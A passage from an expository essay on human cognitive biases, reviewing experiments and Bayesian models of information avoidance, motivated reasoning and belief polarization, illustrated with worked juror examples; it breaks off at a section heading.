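Bosch-Rosa and colleagues came closest to measuring first-impression bias, because participants formed an opinion and then saw further evidence. But a glance at a photograph and a list of true ages aren't equally good evidence, and nobody saw them in the reverse order. Henckel and colleagues didn't test whether early balls influenced students' final answers more than late ones. None of the experiments let people choose between evidence for and against their view, so they provide little evidence about confirmation bias. The political study measured feelings towards parties, not how beliefs changed after people saw the same evidence. A direct test would give supporters and opponents of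 a claim the same file, make it easy to read for some and hard for others, and compare how far apart the two sides ended up.

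## Refusing free information and wanting to believe

A juror might leave a document unread because reading it takes effort, or because she is afraid of what it contains. Such fear can lead to motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered partly by what one wants to be true. Wanting something to be true can produce all three biases even when it saves no effort. Someone may hold on to a pleasant first impression, look for evidence that supports it, and move further in opinion from a person who hopes for the opposite.

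Everyday behaviour rarely reveals why people avoid information. People who skip an expensive medical test may dislike the price, the likely result or both. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) therefore call avoidance "active" only if people know that the information exists and would refuse it even if it were free. They exclude rational inattention, because attending to the information would take attention away from something else.

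Good's theorem implies that someone who only wants to choose well has no reason to refuse free information, so actively avoiding it needs another explanation. Avoidance can be strategic, as when a union leader prefers not to know how low an offer the members would accept because not knowing helps in bargaining. Golman and colleagues argue that people also avoid information because beliefs can themselves be pleasant or painful.

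### Paying not to know

Ganguly and Tasoff (2016), in *Fantasy and Dread*, offered 194 young adults tests for two types of herpes virus. Nearly all of them thought type 2 was worse. According to Claremont Graduate University (2014), the researchers drew blood before offering the choice, so refusing a test didn't let anyone avoid having blood drawn. Participants could give up $10 either to avoid each test or to get it.

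| | Gave up $10 to avoid the test | Gave up $10 to get the test |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 6.7% | 22.7% |
| Type 2 | 11.9% | 25.3% |

The result would have been useful, since people who know they have the virus can try not to pass it on. Hearing it takes only a moment, so the effort of processing it can't plausibly explain why anyone would give up $10 to avoid it. But more than twice as many people paid to learn the result as paid to avoid it. The abstract of *Fantasy and Dread* describes avoidance as three times as likely for type 2, but that figure seems to come from the half of participants who did this part of the study first. In the full sample, avoidance was less than twice as likely for type 2.

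Some people who paid to avoid a test may not have feared the result. Of 25 such people, 15 said in a later survey that they would like to know whether they had the virus. Nine of the other ten said a positive result would cause them unnecessary stress. The experiment is good evidence that fear can outweigh the value of information, but only for a small group.

Golman and colleagues describe an experiment by Eil and Rao in which people took an IQ test or had others rate their looks, then received a hint about their final result. Those whose hint was worse than expected were less likely to want the full result, and some paid to avoid it. The full result was no harder to read after a bad hint than after a good one, so the effort of reading it can't explain the difference.

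In a 1967 study by Brock and Balloun, listeners heard speeches through static, which they could remove by repeatedly pressing a button. Smokers pressed it more during a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than during one supporting the link. Non-smokers did the opposite. Pressing the button took the same effort for both speeches, but smokers did it less for the one that might have given them a reason to quit.

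People also seek out good news that they can't use. Ganguly and Tasoff found that 43% of participants gave up 50 cents to learn immediately whether they had won $100, but only 17.5% did so when the prize was $10. Knowing early couldn't help them make any decision. In five experiments with 2,361 people, *The Demand for and Avoidance of Information* likewise found that people are more inclined to get information when they expect it to be favourable.

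### When ignorance is only inattention

Other apparent examples of active avoidance are less convincing. In a game that Dana, Weber and Kuang introduced in 2007, a player chooses between two options. In an online version, option A pays the player 60 cents and option B pays 50. One option also pays a stranger 50 cents and the other pays the stranger 10. The player doesn't know which is which, but can find out for free before choosing. Many players don't look and take the 60 cents, apparently so that they can be selfish without thinking of themselves as selfish.

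Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, tested this interpretation by giving the player's earnings to a third person, so the player had no selfishness to hide. Across four studies, between 62% and 72% of players didn't look when their own money was at stake, and between 41% and 55% still didn't look when only other people's money was. Exley and Kessler conclude that concern for one's image explains at most 19% to 34% of the avoidance. The published version (2023) reached a similar conclusion with data from 6,421 people.

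They then removed any conflict between the two payoffs. One person received 50 cents whatever the player chose, and looking would raise the other's expected payoff from 30 cents to 50. Between 43% and 47% of players still didn't look. When the payoffs were already on the screen, 92% of players chose the option that paid the other person more, so they weren't indifferent to that person.

A small cognitive cost can explain this. A stranger's 20 cents may not be worth an extra click and another screen to read, but once the payoffs are visible, being generous takes no effort. In another version, Exley and Kessler first asked players whether they wanted to see the payoffs, and only then let them choose an option. Players could no longer skip a screen by staying ignorant, and avoidance fell to 20–25%. But the new layout was also easier to understand, so confusion may have caused some of the earlier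 avoidance.

tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026), in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, put the same people in several situations of this kind, with charities in place of strangers. They recruited 878 people online and found the following.

| What was at stake | Left the payoff hidden |
|---|---|
| Own money against a charity's | 22.5% |
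| One charity's money against another's | 20.4% |
| One charity's money, with no conflict | 13.5% |

A third of the decisions to stay ignorant when people's own money was at stake came from people who stayed ignorant in all three situations, which suggests inattention or a lack of interest. Only 21% of these decisions came from people who fully matched the self-image explanation. These people stayed ignorant only when their own money was at stake, and they were generous when they could see the payoffs but selfish when they could avoid seeing them.

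Inattention is a weaker explanation when avoiding information costs money. Players in these games saved a little effort by not looking, while the people who refused a herpes test gave up $10.

### Demand for neutral information

People may refuse a test because they fear its result, or because they generally undervalue information. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* (Aycinena, Elbittar and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence against the second explanation. In the experiment, 156 students guessed whether a jar was mostly red or mostly blue. Each ball drawn had a 60% chance of matching the jar's main colour. Students got four free balls and could buy up to five more. The experimenters varied how many of the free balls students saw before deciding whether to buy.

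Suppose a student has seen all four free balls, three red and one blue, and so is 69% sure the jar is red. Buying one or two more balls is useless, because even two blue ones would only tie the count. If she has instead seen two red balls and has two free ones still to come, she is again 69% sure, but a single bought ball might decide which color leads in the final count. In the main comparison, students bought at least one ball 53.5% of the time when more free balls were coming, while the best strategy would have been to buy about 15% of the time. When no more were coming, they bought 34.5% of the time, compared with about 4% under the best strategy.

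Students therefore bought more information when it was more useful, but they bought too much of it. They had no reason to hope that the jar was red or blue. If people will overpay for information about a jar, those who refuse a free medical result are probably reacting to what it might reveal.

### Are people who think easily less biased?

The two explanations also seem to predict different effects of reasoning ability. If effort causes the biases, people who find thinking easy should be less biased. But if people reason to defend what they want to believe, better reasoners may defend it more successfully. Golman and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Kahan and colleagues in which people with the most scientific knowledge were the most divided about climate change.

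Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*. They gave 1,111 American adults a table of results and asked what it showed. In one version, the table described patients with a rash.

| | Rash improved | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used a new cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

The rash improved in only 75% of the people who used the cream, compared with 84% of those who didn't. The cream still looks effective because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of users who improved. Other participants saw the same numbers in a table about crime in cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns. The researchers also swapped the column labels for some participants, which reversed the right answer. People who were good with numbers did better on the rash problem. On the handgun problem, they did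 better mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the political divide was widest among the people who were best with numbers.

Kahan and colleagues took this as evidence that people use their ability to protect their political identity. But under the cost explanation, easier thinking doesn't always reduce bias, because bias is greatest at intermediate costs. In Vaccari's example, two jurors can polarize only if the costly clue is worth processing for one of them but not the other. If the clue is so hard to process that neither juror does it, or so easy that both do, their beliefs move in the same direction.

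In the handgun problem, the first glance is like the free clue and the division is like the costly one. People who can't do the division won't check the answer they get at first glance, even if they dislike it. Those who can do it with some effort may check only when that answer seems wrong, and their political views affect what seems wrong. A wider political divide among numerate people could therefore come from the effort of checking as well as from a wish to believe a particular answer.

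Pennycook and Rand (2019) argued for the effort explanation in *Lazy, Not Biased*. Their 3,446 participants judged whether real and false news headlines were accurate and took the Cognitive Reflection Test. Those who scored higher were better at telling true headlines from false ones, even when the headlines suited their politics. If people mainly used reflection to defend their side, we would expect more reflective people to be more willing to believe false headlines that suited their politics. The evidence is only correlational, though, and people who do well on such tests may also know more about the news.

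Later tests did not support the numeracy result. Persson and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with a preregistered plan and did not confirm that numeracy widens the political divide. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) used a large probability sample of Americans, which represents the population better than volunteers do, and found no association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning. These results remove one argument for motives but give the cost explanation little support, because if effort were the main cause of political bias on these problems, we would expect the bias to vary with numerical ability in some way.

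### Fitting both explanations to one task

Gelpí, León-Villagrá and colleagues, in *Resource-rational belief revision can mitigate as well as amplify polarization* (2025), compared the two explanations directly. In their task, taken from a study by Jern and colleagues, even a perfect reasoner's beliefs should sometimes polarize. A patient has one of four diseases, two of type A (A1 and A2) and two of type H (H1 and H2). A test indicates the right disease 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. A doctor runs it twice, getting A1 once and H1 once.

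Suppose the base rates are those in the first column below. To update, we multiply each one by the probability that a patient with that disease would get these two results.

| Disease | Base rate | Probability of the two results | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 5% | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0.0035 |
| A2 | 30% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.0030 |
| H1 | 40% | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 0.0280 |
| H2 | 25% | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.0025 |

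The products add up to 0.037, of which type A accounts for 0.0065, so the probability of type A falls from 35% to about 18%. For someone who has learned the base rates with A and H exchanged, that probability rises from 65% to about 82%. If the test results are instead A2 and H2, both people should end at exactly 50%.

In the first study, 314 people did this task with no reason to prefer either type. When the results should have made them surer, 45% became surer, compared with 31% in a control group whose results should have left their beliefs unchanged. But their average confidence rose no more than the control group's. When the results should have made them less sure, their confidence fell substantially.

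Gelpí and colleagues simulated people with limited resources with a program that tracks only a few possible diseases at a time. The program drops diseases that fit the results badly and sometimes tries others. The version that tracked two diseases fitted the answers best. The data favoured it over a perfect Bayesian by odds of nearly 9 to 1.

In the second study, 1,206 participants read about a problem in their home state, such as an acidic lake or a crop pest. For half of them, one of the two kinds of cause would mean a 5% tax increase, which gave them a motive to prefer the other kind. The programs that modeled motivated reasoning were more likely to try causes the person would prefer. They fitted the data worse than the best program without a motive, by odds of more than 200 to 1. The possible tax increase had no significant overall effect on how people changed their beliefs.

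But the tax was imaginary, so participants lost nothing by accepting the unwelcome answer. Participants whose story included the tax did rate the issue as more relevant to them. Among them, those who found it most relevant moved towards the costly answer, the opposite of wishful thinking. Political views did seem to affect people's beliefs before the tests. Liberals and moderates were more likely to blame human activity for acidic lakes and soil, whatever base rates they had seen.

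The result supports an explanation based on limited resources, but not one based on early stopping. Participants saw both test results, and the program was limited in how many explanations it could consider, not in how much evidence it took in. This limit also made people polarize less than perfect reasoners would, whereas Halpern and Pass use cognitive costs to explain why people polarize when they shouldn't.

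Another experiment did find an effect of motives. Liu (2024), in *Essays on Information and Non-Bayesian Beliefs*, asked people to update their beliefs on political and neutral questions. They favoured both what they already thought likely and what they wanted to be true. The effect of wishes was stronger in later rounds, when people answered faster. Liu suggests that the two changes may be related, in which case saving effort and wishful thinking could reinforce each other.

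### How a wish can enter a Bayesian calculation

In *Bayes or Pascal?*, Rigoli (2026) proposes a way for motives to influence the beliefs of someone who handles the evidence correctly. The person unconsciously goes through two stages. They first calculate a posterior by Bayes' rule. They then assign one value to accepting each hypothesis if it is true and another if it is false, and the hypothesis with the higher expected value becomes their conscious belief. Rigoli compares this to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because of what one stands to gain.

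One of Rigoli's examples is an oil executive considering whether climate change is real or a hoax. Suppose that accepting climate change is worth 2 to the executive whether or not it is real. Accepting the hoax is worth 8 if it is a hoax and 0 if it isn't. If *p* is the probability that climate change is real, the executive believes in the hoax whenever

8 × (1 − *p*) > 2

which means whenever *p* is below 75%. Someone who values only being right changes sides at 50%.

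Suppose that both start at 50%, and that the chance of a major hurricane in any year is 70% if climate change is real and 40% if it isn't. After one hurricane year, both calculate a 64% probability that climate change is real. The neutral person now believes in it, but the executive still believes it is a hoax. A second hurricane year raises the probability to 75.4%, and the executive then believes in climate change too. The executive considers all the evidence and reads it correctly, but needs more of it to accept an unwelcome conclusion.

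Rigoli measures confidence by the difference between the two expected values. After the first hurricane year, accepting the hoax is worth 8 × 0.364 = 2.91 to the executive and accepting climate change is worth 2, so his or her confidence in the hoax is 0.91. Doubling all the values would double the confidence without any change in the evidence. The executive can be confident of something that is probably false, unlike the reader in Halpern and Pass's guessing game, who is calibrated when she stops.

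Rigoli aims to clarify what motivated reasoning could be, not how common it is. The model also shows why raising the stakes can't always distinguish wanting to believe something from a cognitive cost, because a reward for accuracy can reduce bias under either explanation. If someone offered the executive a further 10 for holding the true belief, for example, the executive would accept climate change at any probability above only 57%.

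### Telling a motive from a cost

A more informative test changes which answer people want without changing the evidence or the effort of reading it. Golman and colleagues describe such an experiment, which Babcock and colleagues published in 1995. Pairs of people read the same case file and then negotiated as plaintiff and defendant. Some learned their role before reading and others afterwards. All predicted the judge's decision and earned money for accuracy. Those who knew their role before reading made more biased predictions and were less likely to settle.

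Everyone had the same file to read, so its difficulty can't explain the difference. Knowing their role could still affect which pages people think are worth studying, since a plaintiff needs arguments for the plaintiff's side. An experimenter could rule this out by giving people a reason to hope for one verdict but no case to argue, and checking that they had read every page.

In an experiment by Möbius and colleagues, which Golman and colleagues also describe, people changed their beliefs about their own ability more after good news than after bad, but they reacted too little to both. A processing cost could explain why they reacted too little overall, but not why they reacted less to bad news, which was just as easy to read.

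Someone who leaves a long report unread only to avoid the effort of reading should accept a reliable one-sentence summary if it could affect a decision. But if they fear what the report says, they should refuse the summary too, and might even pay not to hear it.

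## Bayesian explanations without costs

A juror who reads every document, fears none of them and follows Bayes' rule can still look biased. Her view of the verdict can even move further from that of another juror who reads the same file just as carefully, but only if the two disagree about something besides the verdict.

### When two people must move together

Suppose two people take in the same evidence and agree on how likely it was. Let *a* be its probability if the defendant is guilty and *b* its probability if he is innocent. By Bayes' rule, someone who starts with a probability *p* of guilt ends with

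*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

Subtracting *p* gives the change in their belief:

*p*(1 − *p*)(*a* − *b*) / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

For anyone who isn't already certain, everything here except *a* − *b* is positive. So they all move towards guilt if *a* is larger than *b*, and towards innocence if it is smaller. Their starting belief affects only how far they move. This holds whether the evidence is a single page or a whole file of conflicting documents, so mixed evidence can't polarize these people either.

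The proof also rules out a response that sounds reasonable, in which two opponents both become less sure after reading mixed evidence. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, point out that these opponents have also moved in opposite directions, so if moving apart is irrational, moving closer together is too.

### A disagreement about something else

The proof fails if the two people disagree about *a* and *b*. In an example from Jern and colleagues, Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Jones is playing white, so he becomes more confident that Jones is better.

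A further disagreement has this effect only if the third matter affects the evidence by some route other than the hypothesis. Jurors may disagree about whether the defendant was in debt, which affects how likely he is to have committed fraud. But if debt makes no difference to how likely a guilty or an innocent man is to have sent a certain email, the email will move all the jurors' opinions in the same direction.

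Jern and colleagues use this idea to show how people might polarize over the death penalty. Alice is 80% sure that it deters murder and 80% sure that most experts think it doesn't. Bob holds the opposite view on both points. They agree that a study will give the right answer 90% of the time if most experts are right, but only 50% of the time if most experts are wrong, because the experts' bias then distorts the research.

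Alice and Bob now read one study that finds deterrence and one that doesn't. The probability of these two results is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 if the experts are right and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 if they are wrong. Alice's calculation is as follows.

| Does it deter murder? | What most experts think | Alice's prior | Probability of the two results | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | It does | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.0144 |
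| Yes | It doesn't | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.1600 |
| No | It does | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.0100 |
| No | It doesn't | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.0144 |

The products add up to 0.1988. The two rows with deterrence make up 0.1744 of that, so her belief in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%. By the same reasoning, Bob's falls from 20% to 12%. Conflicting studies suggest that the experts are wrong, and she and Bob each think the experts disagree with them.

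If they had read only the study that found deterrence, both would have become more confident in deterrence, Alice rising to 93% and Bob to 33%. Their beliefs diverge only after they have read both studies. Lord, Ross and Lepper's students reported roughly this pattern, except that supporters who read the study against deterrence second became slightly more favourable, whereas the model predicts that they would become less so.

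Jern and colleagues don't claim that the students reasoned this way, and the result depends heavily on what people assume about experts. If Alice and Bob each thought that most experts agreed with them, the same two studies would bring Alice down to 69% and Bob up to 31%. One way to find out which assumptions people make is to fit such models to experimental data, as *Rational Irrationality* does for beliefs about climate change.

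Polarization doesn't require very unusual probabilities, though. When Jern and colleagues chose the probabilities of suitable models at random, between 5% and 12% of the trials produced it. They also gave 417 people the disease problem that Gelpí and colleagues later reused, in which two conflicting test results should sometimes make a doctor surer. Among participants who first had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became surer when they should have, compared with 22% of a control group. Without that question, the most common response was to become less sure. So people's beliefs shifted somewhat in the direction the model predicts, but many individuals' beliefs didn't.

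### Private knowledge and public news

People may disagree about the third matter because of what they have learned privately. Andreoni and Mylovanov (2012), in *Diverging Opinions*, imagine a country deciding whether to help rebels overthrow a foreign dictator. Its citizens have formed different impressions of the dictator over the years. As they learn more about the rebels, those who think the dictator is hostile may become surer that the rebels would be an improvement, while those who think he is moderate become surer that they would be worse. As citizens come to agree about the rebels, they can therefore disagree more about whether to help them.

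Andreoni and Mylovanov tested this with 48 students and urns that had two compartments. One compartment held mostly red or mostly green balls, and the other held mostly black or mostly white ones, always in a ratio of three to one. Students bet on whether the urn's majority colors were one of two pairs (red and black, or green and white) or one of the other two (red and white, or green and black). Each student first saw one private draw from the red and green compartment, which doesn't help with the bet without some idea of the other compartment. Everyone then saw the same 14 public draws.

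Suppose one student has privately seen a red ball and another a green one. Both start at 50% for the kind that pairs red with black. If the first public ball is black, the student who saw red goes up to 62.5% and the one who saw green goes down to 37.5%. If further draws made it certain that the black and white compartment was mostly black, they would reach 75% and 25%. In the experiment, disagreement did become more common when all the public draws came from that compartment, but less common when they came from both, because everyone was then learning about both.

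At the end of each game, the students saw the total of everyone's earlier bets and could bet once more. The totals gave enough information about the private draws that people who trusted each other's reasoning would have stopped disagreeing. But some disagreement remained in 9 of the 24 games, and students gave their own earlier bets more than twice as much weight as other people's. Much of this came from the roughly one in five students who had favoured one side after their first draw, when they had no reason to. Private knowledge can explain how the students' opinions diverged, but they must have kept disagreeing because they made mistakes or suspected others of making them.

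### Why whole camps move apart

The examples so far explain why two particular people might polarize. Experiments usually compare whole groups, and explaining why groups polarize takes another step. In a 1991 experiment by Plous, supporters and opponents of nuclear deterrence read about a false alarm that put American forces on heightened alert for three minutes before officials caught the mistake. Supporters became surer that deterrence was safe, and opponents became surer that it wasn't.

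Benoît and Dubra (2019), in *Apparent Bias*, note that one can reasonably read this story either way, because the warning system failed but the safeguards worked. This doesn't explain why the people impressed by the safeguards were mostly those who already supported deterrence. Their explanation is that most participants had heard about the incident before, and that it may have helped make them supporters or opponents in the first place.

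For example, suppose a near miss doubles the odds that people who care most about safeguards give to deterrence being safe, and halves the odds given by people who care most about malfunctions. If everyone starts at 50%, one near miss moves the safeguards group to 67% and the malfunctions group to 33%. Another near miss moves them to 80% and 20%.

Now suppose that the second piece of evidence is of an unfamiliar kind, such as a mixture of psychological and neurological findings about how leaders behave under threat. People may disagree about this too, but there is no reason to expect them to divide into the same camps. Half of each camp might double their odds and the other half might halve them. The camp at 67% then splits between 80% and 50%, and the camp at 33% splits between 50% and 20%. Some pairs of people have polarized, but the camps' averages, now 65% and 35%, have moved slightly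 closer together.

The theory therefore predicts that familiar kinds of mixed evidence will polarize a population and unfamiliar kinds won't. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues found polarization over capital punishment but not over affirmative action, and suggested that their subjects may have known less about the arguments over affirmative action. Benoît and Dubra take this as support for their theory, but they caution against reading too much into it because the experiments were not designed to test it.

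Benoît and Dubra suggest that for capital punishment, the third matter could be why some places adopt it. Suppose murders rise in one place after it adopts the death penalty and fall in another. If places adopt it because murders are about to rise, even one fall is evidence of deterrence, and with their numbers the combined result favours deterrence by 1.26 to 1. If places adopt it for political reasons and murders would probably have fallen anyway, the one rise is evidence against deterrence, and the combined result counts against it by about 1.10 to 1. In their model, everyone would reach the truth after enough studies, although a mixed study could still polarize people before then.

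### Trusting a source less because it disagrees

The third matter can also be how far to trust a source, which people learn partly from what the source tells them. Suppose a juror is 90% sure that a defendant is guilty and reads two newspapers. She thinks each is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or careless (right half of the time).

The first newspaper reports that he is innocent. The probability of this report is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.3 if he is guilty, and 0.7 if he is innocent. Her odds on guilt therefore fall from 9:1 to 27:7, a probability of 79%. Her confidence that the newspaper is reliable also falls, from 50% to 26%, because the probability that it is reliable and prints this report is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09, out of a total probability of 0.34 for the report. The second newspaper then reports that he is guilty.

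| | Probability of guilt | First newspaper is reliable | Second newspaper is reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90% | 50% | 50% |
| First newspaper reports innocence | 79% | 26% | 50% |
| Second newspaper reports guilt | 90% | 21% | 60% |

This looks very much like confirmation bias. The juror had no reason beforehand to trust one newspaper more than the other, and she now thinks the one that agreed with her is almost three times as likely to be reliable. If they disagree about another case, on which she has no opinion, she will be 66% sure that the second newspaper is right. She also has a good reason to read it first, even if both are free and equally easy to read.

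She would have ended with the same beliefs about the defendant and both newspapers whatever order the evidence arrived in. If her initial 90% came from the first documents in a file, the result would still also look like a lasting first impression, because her early view survived and she lost trust in the source that challenged it. A real order effect requires a further limitation, such as keeping only separate running scores for the claim and the source, as a model called BIASR does.

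The juror also shouldn't count her distrust twice. A newspaper that she knew to be right exactly 70% of the time would have taken her to the same 79%, so that figure already allows for the chance that the first newspaper is careless. She could make a similar mistake with the ambiguous email about keeping a deal quiet. Suppose it is a cover-up if the defendant is guilty and an ordinary request if he is innocent, and such emails are equally common in both cases. A juror who is 90% sure of guilt should then be 90% sure that the email is a cover-up, but no surer of guilt than before. If she counts the email as evidence against him, she is using her belief in his guilt to support itself.

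Learning about sources can't polarize two jurors over the verdict if they start with the same trust in each source, because they still agree on how likely the reports are under each verdict and so the proof applies to them. They can still polarize over how much to trust a source. For example, a juror who started only 10% sure of guilt would raise her trust in the first newspaper from 50% to 62% after reading its report. One report on each side could polarize the jurors over guilt only if each started out trusting the newspaper on her own side more.

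### Foreseeing one's own polarization

In all these models, people can't expect their beliefs to shift in a particular direction on average. The philosopher Dorst (2023) argues in *Rational Polarization* that people often do foresee how their opinions will change. For example, in 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate study. Most students at Oxford accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, while most at Harvard rejected it. Cohen could therefore predict which view he would come to hold at each university, although his choice between them was no evidence for or against the distinction.

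Dorst's explanation is that some evidence is ambiguous, meaning a rational person can be unsure how confident it should make them. Suppose someone has seven seconds to decide whether an English word fits P?A?ET. If she thinks of "planet", she knows she should be certain that one does. If she can't think of a word, she may wonder whether she has missed an obvious one. This table compares Dorst's model of such a puzzle with the standard model.

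| What happens | Probability | Confidence that a word fits, standard model | Confidence that a word fits, Dorst's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No word fits | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| A word fits but she misses it | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| A word fits and she finds it | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 1/2 | 7/12 |

The models differ only when she misses a word. Dorst thinks the letters then look a little more like a word, and that she should respond to this even though she can't be sure she has noticed it. In his model, her confidence is never further from the truth than in the standard one, and sometimes it is closer. But on average it rises from 50% to about 58%, and she can predict this rise before she sees the letters.

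Now suppose a fair coin decides each puzzle, and a word fits only if the coin lands heads. After a great many puzzles, she will be almost certain that more than half of the coins landed heads. Someone who gets solvable puzzles on tails will become almost certain that more than half landed tails.

Dorst tested a short version with four coins. Participants whose puzzles were solvable on heads ended with an average confidence in heads of 57.7%, compared with 36.3% for those whose puzzles were solvable on tails. Other participants saw marbles drawn from urns. Their evidence was also stronger on one side than the other, but it was unambiguous, and they polarized significantly less.

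The main objection is that someone who finds no word has learned exactly that she found none. She can work out what this implies from how often she misses words, and her probability that a word fits is then 1/3 whether or not one does, so the predictable drift disappears. Dorst replies that this assumes people can always be certain of what they have learned, which is the point in dispute. The experiment can't settle this. It shows that people drift, but not that they are right to, since participants who overestimated how often they miss words would have drifted too.

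Dorst also concedes that a person who fully satisfies Good's standard can't foresee becoming almost certain of something she now doubts. Someone who foresaw this would expect her final self to make worse bets about the number of heads than she would make now. Dorst therefore requires only that each step improve her expected accuracy on the question she cares about, and lets her forget the letters after each puzzle. A person who thinks about the whole series in advance still has a good reason to refuse it.

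If Dorst is right, the argument applies to much more than word puzzles. Kelly held that people who know they look harder for flaws in unwelcome studies should take that into account. Dorst compares looking for a flaw to looking for a word, because in both cases finding one is clear evidence and failing to find one is ambiguous evidence. People could then polarize even if they knew they searched unevenly. Dorst cites experiments in which telling people to be unbiased didn't help, but getting them to examine both sides equally did. The cognitive-cost explanation also predicts that equal examination would help, but it is harder to reconcile with other studies Dorst cites, in which people who thought harder were more biased.

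### Separating these explanations from cognitive costs

Cognitive costs have the clearest advantage in explaining first-impression bias. A juror who stops reading early gives a different verdict if the file is in reverse order, whereas the models of Jern and colleagues and of Benoît and Dubra give the same final belief in any order. For confirmation bias, each approach explains part of the behavior. Costs explain why a juror leaves a document unopened, but do little to explain why she would read an unwelcome report to the end and trust its author less. Models in which people learn about their sources explain that quite naturally.

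Explanations with and without cognitive costs can both account for belief polarization, but they differ on what would remove it. The believer and the doubter would both have moved towards innocence if they had read all six documents in their shared file. Alice and Bob read both of their studies in full but still polarized. An experimenter could therefore compare the explanations by having some people read everything and giving others convincing information about the third matter, such as why states adopt the death penalty.

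| What the experimenter does | Polarization from unread evidence | Polarization from a third matter |
|---|---|---|
| Makes everyone read everything | Disappears | Remains |
| Gets everyone to agree on the third matter | Remains | Disappears |

People who are made to read a study still may not look for its flaws, because that takes effort too. The experimenter would therefore have to give everyone the same list of flaws and check that they had understood it. Lord, Ross and Lepper came fairly close to this, so disagreement about a third matter explains their result better than unread evidence does. But in Guess and Coppock's larger experiments, supporters and opponents mostly moved in the same direction, so such disagreements are probably seldom strong enough to reverse the effect of the evidence.

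## Mistakes, rules of thumb and cheap approximations

People can also show all three biases because they misread evidence. In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag modelled a reader who takes in every signal and then updates by Bayes' rule. When a signal contradicts what she currently thinks more likely, she misreads it as support with probability *q*, and she doesn't know she does this. She never misreads a signal that agrees with her, or any signal while she is exactly undecided.

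### Reading contrary evidence as support

Suppose each document is right 70% of the time, *q* is one half, and a juror who starts undecided reads three documents pointing to guilt, then three pointing to innocence. She reads the first three correctly, which makes her 92.7% sure of guilt. She then has a 50% chance of misreading each of the three pointing to innocence.

| Contrary documents she misreads | Probability | Final belief in guilt |
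|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 50% |
| One | 3/8 | 84.5% |
| Two | 3/8 | 96.7% |
| All three | 1/8 | 99.4% |

Half the time, she becomes more confident of guilt after three documents that support innocence. If the file were in reverse order, she would be just as likely to end up more confident of innocence.

Rabin and Schrag noted that the effort of processing information could also make people stop paying attention once they are confident. Comparing confidence with accuracy is the clearest way to tell this explanation from misreading. A reader who stops at a lead of three because reading takes effort is 92.7% sure and right 92.7% of the time. A juror who misreads half of the contrary documents and stops at the same lead is just as sure, but right only 78% of the time.

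Overconfidence alone doesn't prove that a juror misreads the documents, though. A juror who reads them correctly but thinks they are right 70% of the time, when the true figure is 60%, does about as badly at a lead of three as one who misreads them. The difference between the two becomes clear with more evidence. Multiplying the prize by 100 raises the best lead in the guessing game to nine, and at that lead both jurors would be 99.95% sure. The one who misjudged the documents' quality would be right 97.5% of the time, but the one who misreads them would be right only 81% of the time.

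A juror who misreads evidence against her current view may stay wrong however much evidence she sees. For example, she may lean towards guilt when the defendant is innocent. If 30% of new documents favour guilt and she misreads half of the other 70%, she sees 65% of the evidence as supporting guilt. Rabin and Schrag prove that permanent error is possible whenever *q*, the chance that she misreads a piece of evidence against her view, exceeds 1 − 1/(2ρ), where ρ is the chance that a piece of evidence is right. With ρ = 0.7, that limit is about 29%. Their formula gives these results for a juror who starts undecided.

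| Chance of misreading a contrary document | Chance of becoming certain of the wrong verdict |
|---|---|
| 25% | 0% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 75% | 27% |
| 100% | 30% |

A misreader who has recently changed her mind can also be too cautious. Suppose two jurors each remember three documents for guilt and two for innocence, so both are 70% sure of guilt. An observer who knew about their bias and the order in which they remembered the documents would reach different conclusions.

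| Order the juror remembers | Her belief in guilt | What the observer would conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Three for guilt, then two for innocence | 70% | 42% |
| Two for innocence, then three for guilt | 70% | 81% |

The first juror may have misread her second and third documents, but the two she remembers as contrary must really have been contrary. The second juror may have misread her second document while she still leaned towards innocence. Rabin and Schrag show that overconfidence is more common overall, because people have usually held their current view for most of the time they were gathering evidence.

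Misreading can also polarize people in a way that an outsider can predict. Suppose the defendant is innocent. The believer, who is 70% sure of guilt, and the doubter, who is 30% sure, read the same document. On average, the believer's probability of guilt rises to 72% and the doubter's falls to 21%. When there are only two hypotheses, people who read the evidence correctly can polarize only by chance.

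Good's theorem doesn't hold for someone who misreads evidence. Suppose the juror who stops at a lead of three can take a bet that wins 1 if she is right and loses 5 if she is wrong. At 92.7% confidence, she expects to gain 0.56 on average, but at her true accuracy she loses 0.32. If she had read nothing, she would have declined the bet. Similarly, Rabin and Schrag argue that an employer may not want to reward a biased employee for gathering information, even when it costs almost nothing, because the employee may become overconfident and invest too much in risky projects.

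### Evidence of misreading

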